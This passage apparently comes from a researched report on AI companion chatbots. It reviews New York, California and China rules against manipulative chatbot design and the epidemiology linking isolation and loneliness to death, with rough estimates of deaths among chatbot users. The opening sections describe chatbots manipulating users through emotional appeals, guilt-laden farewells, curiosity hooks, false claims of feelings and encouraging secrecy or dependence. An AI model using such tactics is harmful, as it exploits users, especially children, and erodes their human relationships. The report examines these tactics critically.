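- claiming a personal relationship with the user
- flattery and emotional appeals
- unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- using personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
- encouraging users to isolate themselves or keep the conversations secret
- putting engagement above the chatbot's safety rules

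The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The ban also covers users whose age the company hasn't checked, so adults may get the restricted version until they prove their age. It applies to both companion apps and general-purpose assistants, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Including general-purpose assistants makes sense if the aim is to reach people who use AI for company, since most of them use those assistants.

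The experiments support some of these bans better than others. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot that claims to have feelings and shows personal interest makes people more attached, and that personal conversations make them rely on it more. Memory had little effect on attachment, so the 12-hour limit may achieve less than its strictness suggests. All the participants were adults, and children may respond differently.

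The ban on emotional appeals probably covers "I need you". It may not cover the hint about "one more thing", which kept people longest, because the hint appeals to curiosity and need not mention feelings. The attorney general can also ban other features that simulate companionship or deceive children, but it is unclear whether such a hint would qualify.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who thinks the law's vague wording could make it hard to enforce. She asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a child writes that her dog has died and the chatbot says it is sorry, a court might have to decide whether the chatbot claimed to feel an emotion.

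California took a different approach in September 2026. As Levy reports, its new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they have done to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit. This gives companies more freedom in how they design chatbots, but the law's effect depends on what the auditors measure. An audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues could detect manipulative farewells in a few hundred short conversations, but not whether children see less of their friends.

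China's rules address displacement most directly. Five government agencies issued them, and they took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). An earlier draft responded to worries about addiction to humanlike chatbots, which Chinese policy discussions often linked to the case of a Character.AI user (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

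According to Just Security, the final rules prohibit companies from "excessively catering to users" in ways that make them dependent or damage their real relationships. Companies must also warn users about overdependence. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14.

China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). They clearly cover companion apps, but may not cover a general-purpose assistant that someone gradually comes to treat as a friend, or one that only answers the questions he used to ask his brother.

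The ban on damaging relationships may also be hard to enforce. A company can see that a user talks to her AI companion for three hours every evening, but not whether she would otherwise have been with friends or alone. To find out, it would have to randomly assign some users to a less engaging version for several months and ask both groups how often they see other people. Companies already run such experiments to measure retention, so they would mainly need to add that question.

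## Cohort studies: how isolation and loneliness relate to death

Nearly all the evidence on whether a lack of company shortens lives comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record how isolated or lonely people are and then track who dies over the following years.

### Relative risk and hazard ratio

In *Social isolation and all-cause mortality* (2018), Laugesen, Baggesen and colleagues followed 21,604 Danish adults for up to seven years. Among the men, 11% of the most isolated died, compared with 5.4% of the best connected, a relative risk of about 2.

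Relative risk depends on how long a study follows people, because everyone eventually dies. Suppose that each year 10% of the isolated people who are still alive die, and 5% of the connected people. After one year the relative risk is 2. After ten years, 65% of the isolated people and 40% of the connected people have died, so the relative risk has fallen to 1.6, although isolated people are still dying at twice the rate. The hazard ratio avoids this problem by comparing death rates among people who are still alive. In this example it stays at about 2.

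Neither ratio shows how many extra people die, because that also depends on how many would have died anyway. A relative risk of 1.3 means 30 extra deaths per 1,000 people if 100 of them would have died anyway, but only three extra deaths if 10 would have.

### From one Californian county to millions of people

In 1979, Lisa Berkman and Leonard Syme published a study of adults in Alameda County, California. They scored people on four kinds of social tie: a partner, contact with friends and relatives, religious activity, and membership of clubs or other organisations. Over nine years, 371 of the 4,725 participants died (Naito, McKee and colleagues, 2023, *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality*). Those with the fewest ties died at two to three times the rate of those with the most. Laugesen and colleagues write that this held regardless of people's health, habits and social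 class.

The Danish researchers rebuilt the same index. Before adjustment, the most isolated men died at 2.4 times the rate of the best connected, and the most isolated women at 2.7 times. After adjustment for income, education, lifestyle and health, the ratios fell to 1.7 for men and 1.6 for women, and the ratio for women was no longer statistically significant.

Single studies vary a lot, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. The most influential, *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), pooled 148 studies with 308,849 people. The average age at the start was 64, and the studies lasted an average of 7.5 years. People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of survival.

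When deaths are common, a 50% difference in odds means a smaller difference in risk, and on average 29% of participants died during these studies. If 25% of well-connected people die, one dies for every three who survive. Raising those odds by 50% gives one death for every two survivors, so 33% die, a relative risk of about 1.33. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues also used the least adjusted result from each study to make the studies easier to compare, which probably made the link look stronger.

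Holt-Lunstad and other colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2015, *Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality*, this time using results that controlled for several other explanations. It covered 70 studies and 3.4 million people. The risk of death was 29% higher for isolated people, 26% higher for lonely people and 32% higher for people living alone, according to *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral*. The German review *Loneliness as health risk* reports that the link was stronger in studies where the average age was under 65.

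In 2023, a team at Harbin Medical University in China analyzed 90 cohort studies covering about 2.2 million people. The British Psychological Society reports that the team used the results that controlled for as many other factors as possible. In the general population, isolation was associated with a relative risk of death of 1.32, and loneliness with one of 1.14.

The estimates for isolation have barely changed. Naito and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found a hazard ratio of 1.33. The estimates for loneliness have fallen, from an odds ratio of 1.45 in 2010 to 1.26 in 2015 and 1.22 in *Association of loneliness with all-cause mortality* (Rico-Uribe, Caballero and colleagues, 2018). The meta-analyses include many of the same studies, so their agreement about isolation is weaker evidence than it seems.

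The largest review of older adults, *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025), covers 86 studies. The pooled hazard ratio for loneliness was again 1.14, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 1.18. That margin applies only to the average across studies. Nakou and colleagues also calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall between 0.89 and 1.46, so in some populations lonely people may die no sooner than people who aren't lonely.

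Nakou and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Naito and colleagues found the same for isolation. The true averages may therefore be somewhat lower than the published ones.

### Fifteen cigarettes a day

Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, wrote that loneliness and weak social connections go with a loss of lifespan similar to that from smoking 15 cigarettes a day. Our World in Data's *Loneliness and Social Connections* notes how often the news media have repeated the figure. The Conversation's *Is loneliness really as damaging to your health as smoking 15 cigarettes* traces it to the 2010 meta-analysis, which gave separate results for different measures of people's relationships:

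| Measure | Odds ratio for survival | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of social tie combined | 1.91 | 0.65 |
| Loneliness | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| Social isolation | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| Being married | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| Support received | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Living alone | 1.19 | 0.17 |

For loneliness, isolation and living alone, the ratio compares people without the problem to people with it.

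The logarithms help identify which measure the comparison with smoking uses. *Lacking social connection is as dangerous as smoking up to 15 cigarettes*, a graphic from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), puts lacking social connection at about 0.64 (margin of error 0.49 to 0.8) and smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day at 0.52. The axis label mentions only odds, but 0.64 and its margin almost exactly match the logarithms for the table's top row.

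So the comparison concerns people who score low on a combined measure of marriage, network size and participation in social life. On the same scale, loneliness would come to 0.37, well below smoking and a little above six alcoholic drinks a day, at 0.31. The loneliness figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight studies. The smoking figure covers anyone who smokes up to 15 cigarettes a day, including people who smoke two or three.

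Public bodies have added to the confusion between isolation and loneliness. Aneurin Bevan University Health Board's *Health Risks of Loneliness* applies the cigarette comparison to loneliness and gives 29% as the increase in risk, but 29% was the 2015 figure for isolation.

The smoking figure came from other research, on different people and with different adjustments. In *Are a lack of social relationships and cigarette smoking really equally powerful*, Batty, Zaninotto and colleagues (2021) instead measured smoking, isolation and loneliness in the same people, using two British cohorts of 466,876 and 7,505 members. In both, smoking had the strongest link with death, followed by isolation and then loneliness. Isolation and smoking had similar links with deaths from heart disease and stroke.

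Batty and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex. Since isolated people smoke more, smoking probably caused some of the deaths linked to isolation, so the real gap in risk between isolation and smoking may be wider than the study found. Their comparison is much better evidence than the graphic, and it doesn't support equating either loneliness or isolation with smoking.

### 871,000 deaths a year

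In 2025, the World Health Organization linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year. This figure is an estimate rather than a count, because death certificates do not list loneliness as a cause. Such estimates combine the share of people who are lonely with how much higher their death rate is than that of people who are not.

A rough version of the calculation shows how much the estimated number of deaths from loneliness depends on the risk ratio. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people are lonely, and about 60 million people die each year. If loneliness multiplies the risk of death by 1.14, it accounts for about 2.3% of deaths, or 1.4 million. The total is lower if older people, who account for most deaths, are lonely less often than the young. The same calculation gives about 2.5 million deaths with the 2015 ratio of 1.26 and none with a ratio of 1.

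Loneliness would therefore have to cause the whole difference in death rates for the 871,000 deaths to be an estimate of how many people would live longer without it. The figure also leaves out people who are isolated but not lonely, although isolation is more strongly linked to death than loneliness is in the most recent large meta-analysis.

### Poverty, smoking and depression

Isolated people differ from others in many ways that shorten life. In the Danish cohort, 42% of the most isolated people smoked, against 19% of the best connected. Researchers try to adjust for these differences by comparing isolated and connected people who are alike in income, smoking and so on.

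The most thorough attempt is *Contribution of risk factors to excess mortality in isolated and lonely individuals* (2017), in which Elovainio, Hakulinen and colleagues followed 466,901 people in UK Biobank for an average of 6.5 years, during which 11,593 died. UK Biobank is a study of people aged 40 to 69 and is also the larger of Batty's two cohorts.

| Adjusted for | Isolation | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
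| Age, sex, ethnicity and chronic disease | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| All of these, plus income, education, neighbourhood, habits, depression, cognition, physical measurements and self-rated health | 1.26 | 0.99 |

Isolated people's excess risk fell from 73% to 26%, so the additional factors accounted for almost two-thirds of it. For lonely people, the excess disappeared. Depression and self-rated health explained most of the link with loneliness. Income and education, habits, and self-rated health each explained about a third of the link with isolation when the researchers considered them separately.

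Adjusting for smoking can hide some of the harm that isolation does. If a widower starts smoking again because nobody at home objects, his smoking is part of that harm. If he had always smoked and his friends stopped visiting because of it, the adjustment would be right. Both probably happen. In *New findings suggest smoking increases social isolation and loneliness*, Head reports that people who smoked had less social contact over time.

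The same problem affects depression, which can result from loneliness as well as cause it, so the ratio of 0.99 doesn't prove that loneliness is harmless. The true ratio for isolation may also be lower than 1.26, because a few questions about income and habits cannot capture a lifetime of poverty or heavy drinking, and whatever they miss may still inflate the estimate.

The Jackson Heart Study, a smaller US cohort of African-Americans, had a similar result for isolation. *Social integration and risk of mortality among African-Americans* reports that highly isolated people died at 1.35 times the rate of moderately isolated people, or 1.19 times after adjustment for health conditions and behaviour. Few participants were highly isolated, and chance could explain either ratio.

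In UK Biobank, only isolation predicted death when researchers analysed isolation and loneliness together. Yoneda, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Is My Loneliness Killing Me?*, ran identical analyses on 11 studies with 175,070 participants from 18 countries and instead found that loneliness was more strongly linked to a higher risk of death than isolation was. The link with loneliness remained after they adjusted for isolation.

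The disagreement may come partly from how the studies measured loneliness. People counted as lonely in UK Biobank only if they said both that they often felt lonely and that they never or almost never confided in anyone close, and only 6% said both. Someone who felt lonely every day but confided in her sister once a month counted as not lonely, which could hide some of the effect. Yoneda and colleagues also studied older adults, and they submitted their plan for review before they knew the results, which makes a chance finding less likely. Still, adjusting for isolation does not account for depression or poor health, which explained most of the link in UK Biobank.

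### Does illness come first?

The simplest way to check for reverse causation, in which illness leads to isolation, is to exclude people who were ill at the start. Among UK Biobank members without chronic disease, isolation was still associated with a hazard ratio of 1.22 after full adjustment. Laugesen and colleagues found that excluding people who were terminally ill or had several serious conditions made little difference to their results.

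These checks make it unlikely that known illness explains the whole link, but they can't account for undiagnosed illness. A man with early heart failure may give up his bowls club because he gets tired, a year or two before he sees a doctor.

If undiagnosed or worsening illness partly explains the link between loneliness and death, the excess risk should be highest soon after loneliness is recorded and then shrink. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* (Akinyemi, Eze and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern. It used records from 65 US health care organisations to compare 28,944 patients whose doctors had recorded loneliness or a related problem with the same number of similar patients. The hazard ratio was 1.52 over the first year, 1.35 over three years and 1.29 over five.

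The later ratios are averages that still include the first year. Calculating each period separately, using the study's survival figures, gives a steeper fall. The percentages are the share of patients alive at the start of each period who died during it.

| Period | Lonely patients | Other patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 5.6% | 4.6% | 1.2 |
| Years 4 and 5 | 5.1% | 4.5% | 1.1 |

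Akinyemi and colleagues attribute the fall to survivor selection, in which the most vulnerable lonely patients die early and leave a hardier group. This could be part of the explanation. If the ratio had stayed at 1.5, about 6.9% of the lonely patients would have died in years 2 and 3, rather than 5.6%. Early deaths could account for that shortfall only if most of the extra patients who died in the first year would otherwise have died within the next two years. People that close to death were probably seriously ill when the doctor recorded that they were lonely.

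The way patients entered the study also suggests that the lonely patients were already sicker. They could qualify through any contact with the health system, including an emergency visit or a hospital stay, while the comparison patients needed two kinds of ordinary outpatient visit. Hospital staff have a particular reason to record that someone lives alone, because they must decide whether that person can safely go home. The researchers matched patients on 12 groups of conditions, such as heart failure and cancer, but not on the severity of those conditions, or on dementia, general frailty or income.

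The study used diagnostic codes for living alone, social exclusion, trouble adjusting to a new stage of life, and burn-out, rather than a measure of loneliness itself. When the researchers kept only the codes for living alone and trouble adjusting, the hazard ratio for the first year rose to 2.21. After five years, the share of patients who had died was no longer higher in the lonely group, but the hazard ratio was still elevated.

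Results for younger patients fit the illness explanation less well. Among people aged 18 to 64, the hazard ratio fell only from 1.42 to 1.34 over the five years. However, only 118 lonely patients of that age died in the first year, against 84 others, so the early figure is imprecise. Isolation could also cause an early peak by killing quickly, for example because nobody calls an ambulance. Still, prior illness probably explains much of the excess in the first year. The ratios of 1.1 to 1.2 in later years are close to the 1.14 from the meta-analyses, but differences in income could account for some or all of this remaining excess.

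### Genetic studies

In Mendelian randomisation, researchers use genetic variants to test causation without having to measure every difference between lonely people and others. Some variants make people slightly more likely to feel lonely, and children inherit them largely at random. If loneliness causes heart disease, people with more of these variants should have more heart disease. Reverse causation is less of a problem because illness in later life cannot change the genes someone was born with.

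In 2024, Liang and colleagues used data from UK Biobank to test whether loneliness causes disease. People who felt lonely had higher rates of 30 of the 56 diseases they examined. The researchers had suitable genetic data to test for causation in 26 of those 30. They found no sign that loneliness caused 20 of them, including heart disease and type 2 diabetes, but it might be a cause of the other six, which include depression.

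A 2026 study, *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, added comparisons between siblings, who share a childhood home and many of their genes. It found evidence that loneliness and isolation worsen mental health, and that loneliness worsens general health. It found no evidence of effects on specific physical diseases, but could not rule them out.

Not all genetic evidence points this way. *Phenome-wide investigation of health outcomes associated with genetic predisposition to loneliness* found that people with a genetic tendency to loneliness had more cardiovascular and metabolic disorders. But the same genes may affect both loneliness and health without one causing the other. *Elucidating the genetic basis of social interaction and isolation* found a strong genetic correlation (0.84) between loneliness and depressive symptoms. It also found evidence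 that a higher body weight makes people lonelier, which would produce a link between loneliness and heart disease even if loneliness did not harm the heart.

The genetic results weaken the case that loneliness kills by causing physical disease, but they are less informative about isolation and death. The variants have small effects, so a modest harm could go undetected. More importantly, the studies measured who fell ill, while isolation might affect who survives an illness. For example, someone who has a heart attack while alone may die of it even if being alone didn't cause it.

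### Trials that added social support

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of isolation, but they can give support to people who lack it. The best-known trial is ENRICHD, whose main results were published in 2003. It randomly assigned 2,481 Americans to usual care or cognitive behavioural therapy. All of them had recently had a heart attack and were depressed or had little social support. The therapy modestly improved both depression and social support. After an average of 29 months, about 24% of the patients in each group had died or had another heart attack.

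This is evidence against the idea that a modest increase in perceived support saves lives soon after a heart attack. It is weaker evidence about friendship, because the patients got a therapist for a few months, not a spouse or a circle of friends. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues make a similar point about earlier trials, most of which provided support from strangers, whereas the cohort studies measured relationships that people already had. Support received was also one of the weakest predictors of survival in their meta-analysis.

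Other trials are more encouraging. In 2021, Smith, Holt-Lunstad and colleagues pooled 106 trials of psychosocial support for patients and found about 20% higher odds of survival among those who received it. The benefit came from programmes that encouraged healthy behaviour, and those without that aim showed no clear effect. This suggests that other people can help patients live longer by changing how the patients behave. It does not show that relieving loneliness has the same effect, and none of these results concerns healthy people who see less of their friends.

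### How a lack of company might kill

Stress is the explanation that depends most on feeling lonely. Akinyemi and colleagues describe research in which loneliness raises levels of stress hormones such as cortisol, which over time can increase inflammation and damage blood vessels. This would put a woman who feels lonely in a crowded house at greater risk than a contented hermit. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues describe a related idea, that relationships protect people by making illness, bereavement and other troubles less stressful. Believing that help is available may be enough to reduce stress, at least until someone needs the help.

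In UK Biobank data, Elovainio and colleagues found that blood pressure, body weight and grip strength together explained only 10% of the link between isolation and death. This gives little support to the idea that isolation raises the risk of death mainly through the body's response to stress, but it is a weak test because they did not include measures of cortisol or inflammation.

Loneliness and isolation can both affect health behaviour. A man may drink because he feels lonely, or because nobody is there to comment on how much he drinks. Friends and relatives also set an example and give people reasons to look after themselves, such as having to collect grandchildren from school. Smoking, drinking and exercise explained about a third of the link between isolation and death in UK Biobank, more than three times as much as the physical measurements did.

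Practical help depends on having people who can provide it, whether or not a person feels lonely. A neighbour can fetch a prescription, for example, or drive someone to a hospital appointment. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues cite research in which patients with more support followed their treatment better and spent less time in hospital.

Finally, other people may notice an illness before the patient does. A wife who sees one side of her husband's face droop can call an ambulance within minutes. If he lived alone, he might lie on the floor until the next day. This kind of help depends almost entirely on someone being there, or at least phoning every morning and worrying when nobody answers.

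Some evidence fits this explanation. In the Danish cohort, after full adjustment, men without a partner died at 1.5 times the rate of other men, and women without a partner died at 1.7 times the rate of other women. Infrequent contact with friends and relatives had no clear link with death. Batty and colleagues also found that isolation, unlike loneliness, came closest to smoking for deaths from heart disease and stroke, where fast treatment matters.

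The meta-analyses disagree on whether living alone is among the strongest predictors of death, as it should be if having someone in the house were the main protection. In the 2010 meta-analysis it was the weakest predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.19, while in the 2015 one it carried a slightly higher risk than either isolation or loneliness. Partners also share an income and influence each other's habits, so the Danish result may be due as much to money and diet as to someone noticing a stroke.

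## Whether the mortality findings carry over to chatbot users

A warning that chatbots could shorten lives "like isolation does" can mean three different things:

- **Same isolation.** Chatbots leave people with as little company as the isolated people in the cohort studies had.
- **Same lost protection.** Users keep their ties but lose some of what those ties did for them, such as a sister who nags them to see a doctor.
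- **Same size.** The risk of death rises by about as much as it does in the cohort studies, roughly 30%.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a user might lose protection that relationships provide without ever counting as isolated, and her risk of death might then rise by far less than 30%.

People who hope that chatbots will save lives make a similar inference. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites the higher mortality of lonely and isolated people, then suggests that conversational AI might help. Chatbots could save lives by relieving loneliness only if the feeling of loneliness itself causes deaths.

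### What researchers have studied

No published study seems to have followed companion chatbot users to find out whether they die earlier or become physically ill more often. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes displacement as documented for some groups of users, but its causal effect on whole populations as "not yet quantified".

The nearest evidence on physical health concerns chatbots built to change habits. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* finds fairly consistent short-term improvements in health behaviour from such products. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* summarises a pilot trial by Oh and colleagues with 36 patients, in which people who used a relational chatbot were more physically active than a control group. But we can infer little from these results about chatbots designed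 to be romantic partners.

Any claim about chatbots and mortality therefore combines an estimate of how much chatbots change users' social contact with an estimate of how much social contact affects survival, and the two estimates come from studies of different people.

### Do chatbots make people as isolated as the people in cohort studies?

Epidemiologists set a fairly demanding standard for isolation. Lyu, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Social Isolation Changes and Long-Term Outcomes Among Older Adults*, used a common five-point index in a study of 13,649 Americans aged 50 or over. People score a point for each of the following:

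1. being unmarried or living alone
2. contact with their children less than once a month
3. contact with other relatives less than once a month
4. contact with friends less than once a month
5. no monthly participation in a club or other group

Two points or more count as isolation. Phone calls, letters and emails all count as contact.

A married woman who sees her son and her sister every week, meets a friend on Fridays and sings in a choir would score zero for isolation. If a chatbot led her to see all of them half as often, she would still score zero. To count as isolated, for example, she would have to leave the choir and lose touch with her friends.

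The measured effects of chatbots are, on average, far smaller than that. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks raised the frequency of in-person contact by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Among the Character.AI users studied by Zhang and colleagues, engagement one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people. Because these are averages, a few people could still have lost most of their social contact.

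People who already have few ties need to lose much less to count as isolated. A man who lives alone already scores one point, so giving up his only club would be enough. Lyu and colleagues also found that an increase in isolation was somewhat more strongly linked with death in people who were isolated to begin with. In that group, people who became more isolated over four years then died at 1.29 times the rate of those whose isolation did not change, compared with 1.10 times among people who had not been isolated. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

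Chatbots might also prevent people from forming relationships. A 25-year-old who stops dating because a companion chatbot gives him all he needs loses no existing relationship, but he may be living alone at 60 as a result. This seems the most plausible way for chatbots to produce the isolation that epidemiologists measured, since having a partner was strongly linked to survival in the Danish cohort. It is also the hardest to study, because companion chatbots have existed for only a few years.

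Isolated people in the mortality cohorts often stay isolated for years. In a Norwegian study of adults aged 25 to 69 at the start, *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, about half of the most isolated people were still in that group seven years later, while only a quarter of the lonely people were still lonely. Nobody knows whether isolation that began with a chatbot would be as persistent. It could continue after a user deletes the app, because replacing lost friends takes time.

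### Losing protection without losing ties

A person can keep every tie the index counts and still lose some of the protection those ties provide. Suppose a man mentions a persistent cough to ChatGPT instead of to his brother. The brothers still meet at Christmas and speak on birthdays, so his score on the index stays the same, but his brother has no chance to tell him to have the cough checked.

In *Chronic loneliness and isolation phenotypes, incident functional impairment and mortality in England*, Gao, Steptoe and Fancourt (2025) followed 5,131 older adults for about ten years. Those who had been isolated throughout the four years before that had a 69% higher risk of dying of cancer than people who had not been isolated, but loneliness was not linked to cancer deaths. The researchers think that isolated people may hear less encouragement to see a doctor about early symptoms, so their cancers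 are found later. They treat the cancer finding as exploratory, and people with undiagnosed cancer may also withdraw from company because they feel ill.

Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests that chatbots replace some requests for help. Most of these requests probably had little to do with health, but even a call about a recipe gives the other person a chance to notice that something is wrong.

A chatbot may give better advice than a brother would. It might tell a man with a cough to see a doctor that week, when his brother would have dismissed it as normal for winter. It can also remind people to take their tablets. But a text chatbot can't see that someone has lost weight, or drive them to the hospital.

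Some of the protection that relationships provide should survive a modest fall in contact. If a husband spends an hour less each evening talking to his wife, she can still call an ambulance if he has a stroke. Advice and encouragement probably decline more steadily as people talk less. No one has tested whether heavy chatbot users go to the doctor later or are less careful about taking their medicine, so it is plausible but unproven that they lose some of this protection.

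### How many deaths might isolation cause?

Even a rough calculation helps to show which assumptions matter. Take a million chatbot users and assume that:

- chatbots cause 1% of them, or 10,000 people, to become isolated
- 0.2% of users would die each year anyway, a guess meant to represent fairly young adults
- isolation multiplies the risk of death by 1.32, the figure from the 2023 meta-analysis, and is the cause of the whole increase

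Of the 10,000 users, 20 would die in a year without the chatbots and 26.4 with them, an increase of 6.4. If the users were older and 2% would die each year without the chatbots, there would be 64 extra deaths a year. A 2% rate is realistic for people in their late sixties, since about 2.7% of Gao and colleagues' participants died each year.

The 1% is the weakest assumption, because nobody has counted how many people become isolated through using chatbots. The result is proportional to this figure, so 5% would mean 32 extra deaths among the younger users. The table keeps the 1% and varies the other assumptions.

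| Assumption about isolation | Extra deaths a year at 0.2% mortality | At 2% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.32, all of it causal | 6.4 | 64 |
| Ratio of 1.32, half of the excess causal | 3.2 | 32 |
| Ratio of 1.14, all of it causal | 2.8 | 28 |
| Ratio of 1.14, half of the excess causal | 1.4 | 14 |
| Ratio of 1.32, all of it causal, isolation lasts three months | 1.6 | 16 |

The ratio of 1.14 comes from Lyu and colleagues' comparison of people who became isolated with people who stayed connected. It applies to chatbot users better than 1.32 does, because most studies behind the higher figure measured isolation only once, so they included many people who had been isolated for decades.

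Even 1.14 may be too high. Among people who were not isolated at first, those who became more isolated died at a rate of 41 per 1,000 a year, against 29 for those whose score did not change. The 42% excess fell to 10% after the researchers accounted for age, wealth, illness, depression and other differences. Differences they could not measure may explain some of the rest. Also, isolated people who gained company were not significantly less likely to die than those whose isolation did not change. If isolation kills, one would expect ending it to help, unless the damage is permanent or takes longer to reverse.

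The last row of the table assumes that the extra risk starts when isolation starts and stops when it ends. If the harm builds up over time, a few months of isolation might do almost no harm, and decades could do more than the average ratio suggests. In *Evaluation of Changes in Social Isolation and Loneliness with Incident Cardiovascular Events*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked at this in 18,258 UK Biobank members, who answered the same questions twice, about four years apart.

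| When people were isolated | Hazard ratio | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| At neither survey | 1.00 | (comparison group) |
| Only at the first | 1.22 | 0.93 to 1.60 |
| Only at the second | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.44 |
| At both | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.81 |

In UK Biobank, only lasting isolation had a statistically significant link with death. But only about 60 people died in each of the two middle groups, so their true ratios could easily be as high as the one for lasting isolation. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with ratios of 1.27 for constant isolation and 1.15 for isolation that came and went. Both results are consistent with the idea that harm accumulates, but they don't establish it.

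If the 10,000 younger users stayed isolated for ten years, the first row would add up to about 64 extra deaths, ignoring the effect of aging. Under the same assumptions, 100 million users would have 640 extra deaths a year. That would be a serious harm, but it would raise total deaths among those users by only about a third of 1%.

### How many deaths might loneliness cause?

The trials say more about loneliness than about isolation. Suppose that using AI raises everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the amount by which giving it up reduced loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial, and that the rise lasts. The cohort studies compare lonely people with everyone else, so the calculation needs to convert their ratio into an effect per standard deviation:

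1. Assume that loneliness follows a bell curve and that the loneliest 20% of people count as lonely. The average lonely person is then 1.40 standard deviations above the overall average, and the average person in the other group is 0.35 below it. The gap is 1.75.
2. Assume that loneliness causes the whole of the 14% higher risk found in the 2023 meta-analysis and by Nakou and colleagues, and that each step up in loneliness multiplies the risk by the same factor. The logarithm of 1.14 is 0.131, so one standard deviation adds 0.131 ÷ 1.75, or 0.075.
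3. A tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.0075, which gives a relative risk of about 1.0075.

A user's risk of death would therefore rise by about 0.75%, roughly one-fortieth of the increase linked to isolation. This estimate hardly changes if we count one person in six as lonely, as the World Health Organization does, instead of one in five.

Still, among a million users with a yearly mortality of 0.2%, it would mean about 15 extra deaths a year, more than twice as many as in the isolation example, where the increase was larger but affected only 1% of people. At 2% mortality, it would mean about 150.

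This estimate is even less secure than the one for isolation. Zhao and colleagues' result is compatible with effects from almost zero to nearly twice the size of their estimate, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of about 0 to 30 deaths among the younger users. If loneliness causes only half of the excess risk, the number of deaths falls to between 7 and 8. If it causes none, as the fully adjusted UK Biobank result would suggest, the number is zero. If the increase in loneliness lasts for only one month of the year, the number falls from 15 to about one.

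The second step also assumes that a slight increase in loneliness harms people who are not lonely. If harm begins only when someone counts as lonely, the number of extra deaths depends on how many people cross that line. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the share of lonely people from 20% to about 23%, which would mean about 8 extra deaths instead of 15.

Some studies would give higher estimates. *Loneliness, Social Isolation and All-Cause Mortality in Older Adults* (Barnes, Tkatch and colleagues, 2021) found that severely lonely Americans aged 65 or over died at 1.86 times the rate of those who were not lonely, and moderately lonely ones at 1.51 times. A ratio of 1.5 would roughly triple the estimate of 15 deaths. But only 328 of the 7,982 people in that study died, which suggests a short follow-up. Existing illness influences results most when follow-up is short, so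 the average from dozens of studies is a better guide.

A 0.75% increase in the death rate would be practically impossible to observe directly. A study comparing two groups of equal size would need about 400 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 32% increase, and more than half a million to have the same chance of detecting a 0.75% increase. Researchers could therefore rule out a harm as large as that of isolation, but probably not a very small one spread over many users.

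There is almost no evidence that chatbots raise the average user's risk of death by about as much as isolation does. The minority who become and stay isolated could face a similar increase, though the best evidence on people who become isolated points to a smaller one.

### Less lonely but with less company

Neither calculation covers a user whose loneliness falls while her isolation rises. Suppose a woman has plenty of contact with people but feels that none of them understand her. She starts confiding in a chatbot and stops feeling lonely, but over several years she lets her friendships lapse until she counts as isolated.

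What happens to her risk of death depends on which of the two conditions is harmful:

| What causes the extra deaths | Change in her risk |
|---|---|
| Only loneliness (ratio 1.14) | Falls by 12% |
| Both, independently | Rises by 16% |
| Only isolation (ratio 1.32) | Rises by 32% |

The middle row divides 1.32 by 1.14, which assumes that each ratio reflects only its own condition, but many of the original studies did not separate the two conditions.

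Most of the evidence suggests that relieving an isolated chatbot user's loneliness would not fully protect them from a higher risk of death. Isolation predicted death better than loneliness did in the largest recent meta-analysis and in UK Biobank. *Association of loneliness and social isolation with all-cause mortality* found that only isolation predicted death over three years among older Mexicans. It also found no interaction between the two, so isolation seemed to carry no less risk for people who did not feel lonely than for those who did. But three years is a short follow-up, and interactions are hard to detect. Yoneda and colleagues found that loneliness was more strongly linked to death than isolation was, so the question remains open.

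Given how isolation might kill, a chatbot seems likely to offer partial protection at best. An isolated user who no longer feels lonely may have less stress and less reason to drink, but nobody will notice if she collapses at home.

Relieving a chatbot user's loneliness could benefit their health even if it did not help them live longer. Gao and colleagues also studied who became unable to manage everyday tasks such as dressing or bathing. The risk of this disability was 58% higher for people who had been lonely throughout the previous four years and 41% higher for those who had been isolated throughout. If loneliness causes some of this disability, a chatbot that relieved loneliness for years might help people stay independent.

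Most lonely people still have human contact that a chatbot could displace. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) reports on a British study of about 4,500 people who were lonely or isolated. About 9% were both, and most were lonely but not isolated. If a chatbot relieves such people's loneliness but reduces their human contact, it may replace a smaller mortality risk, from loneliness, with a larger one, from isolation.

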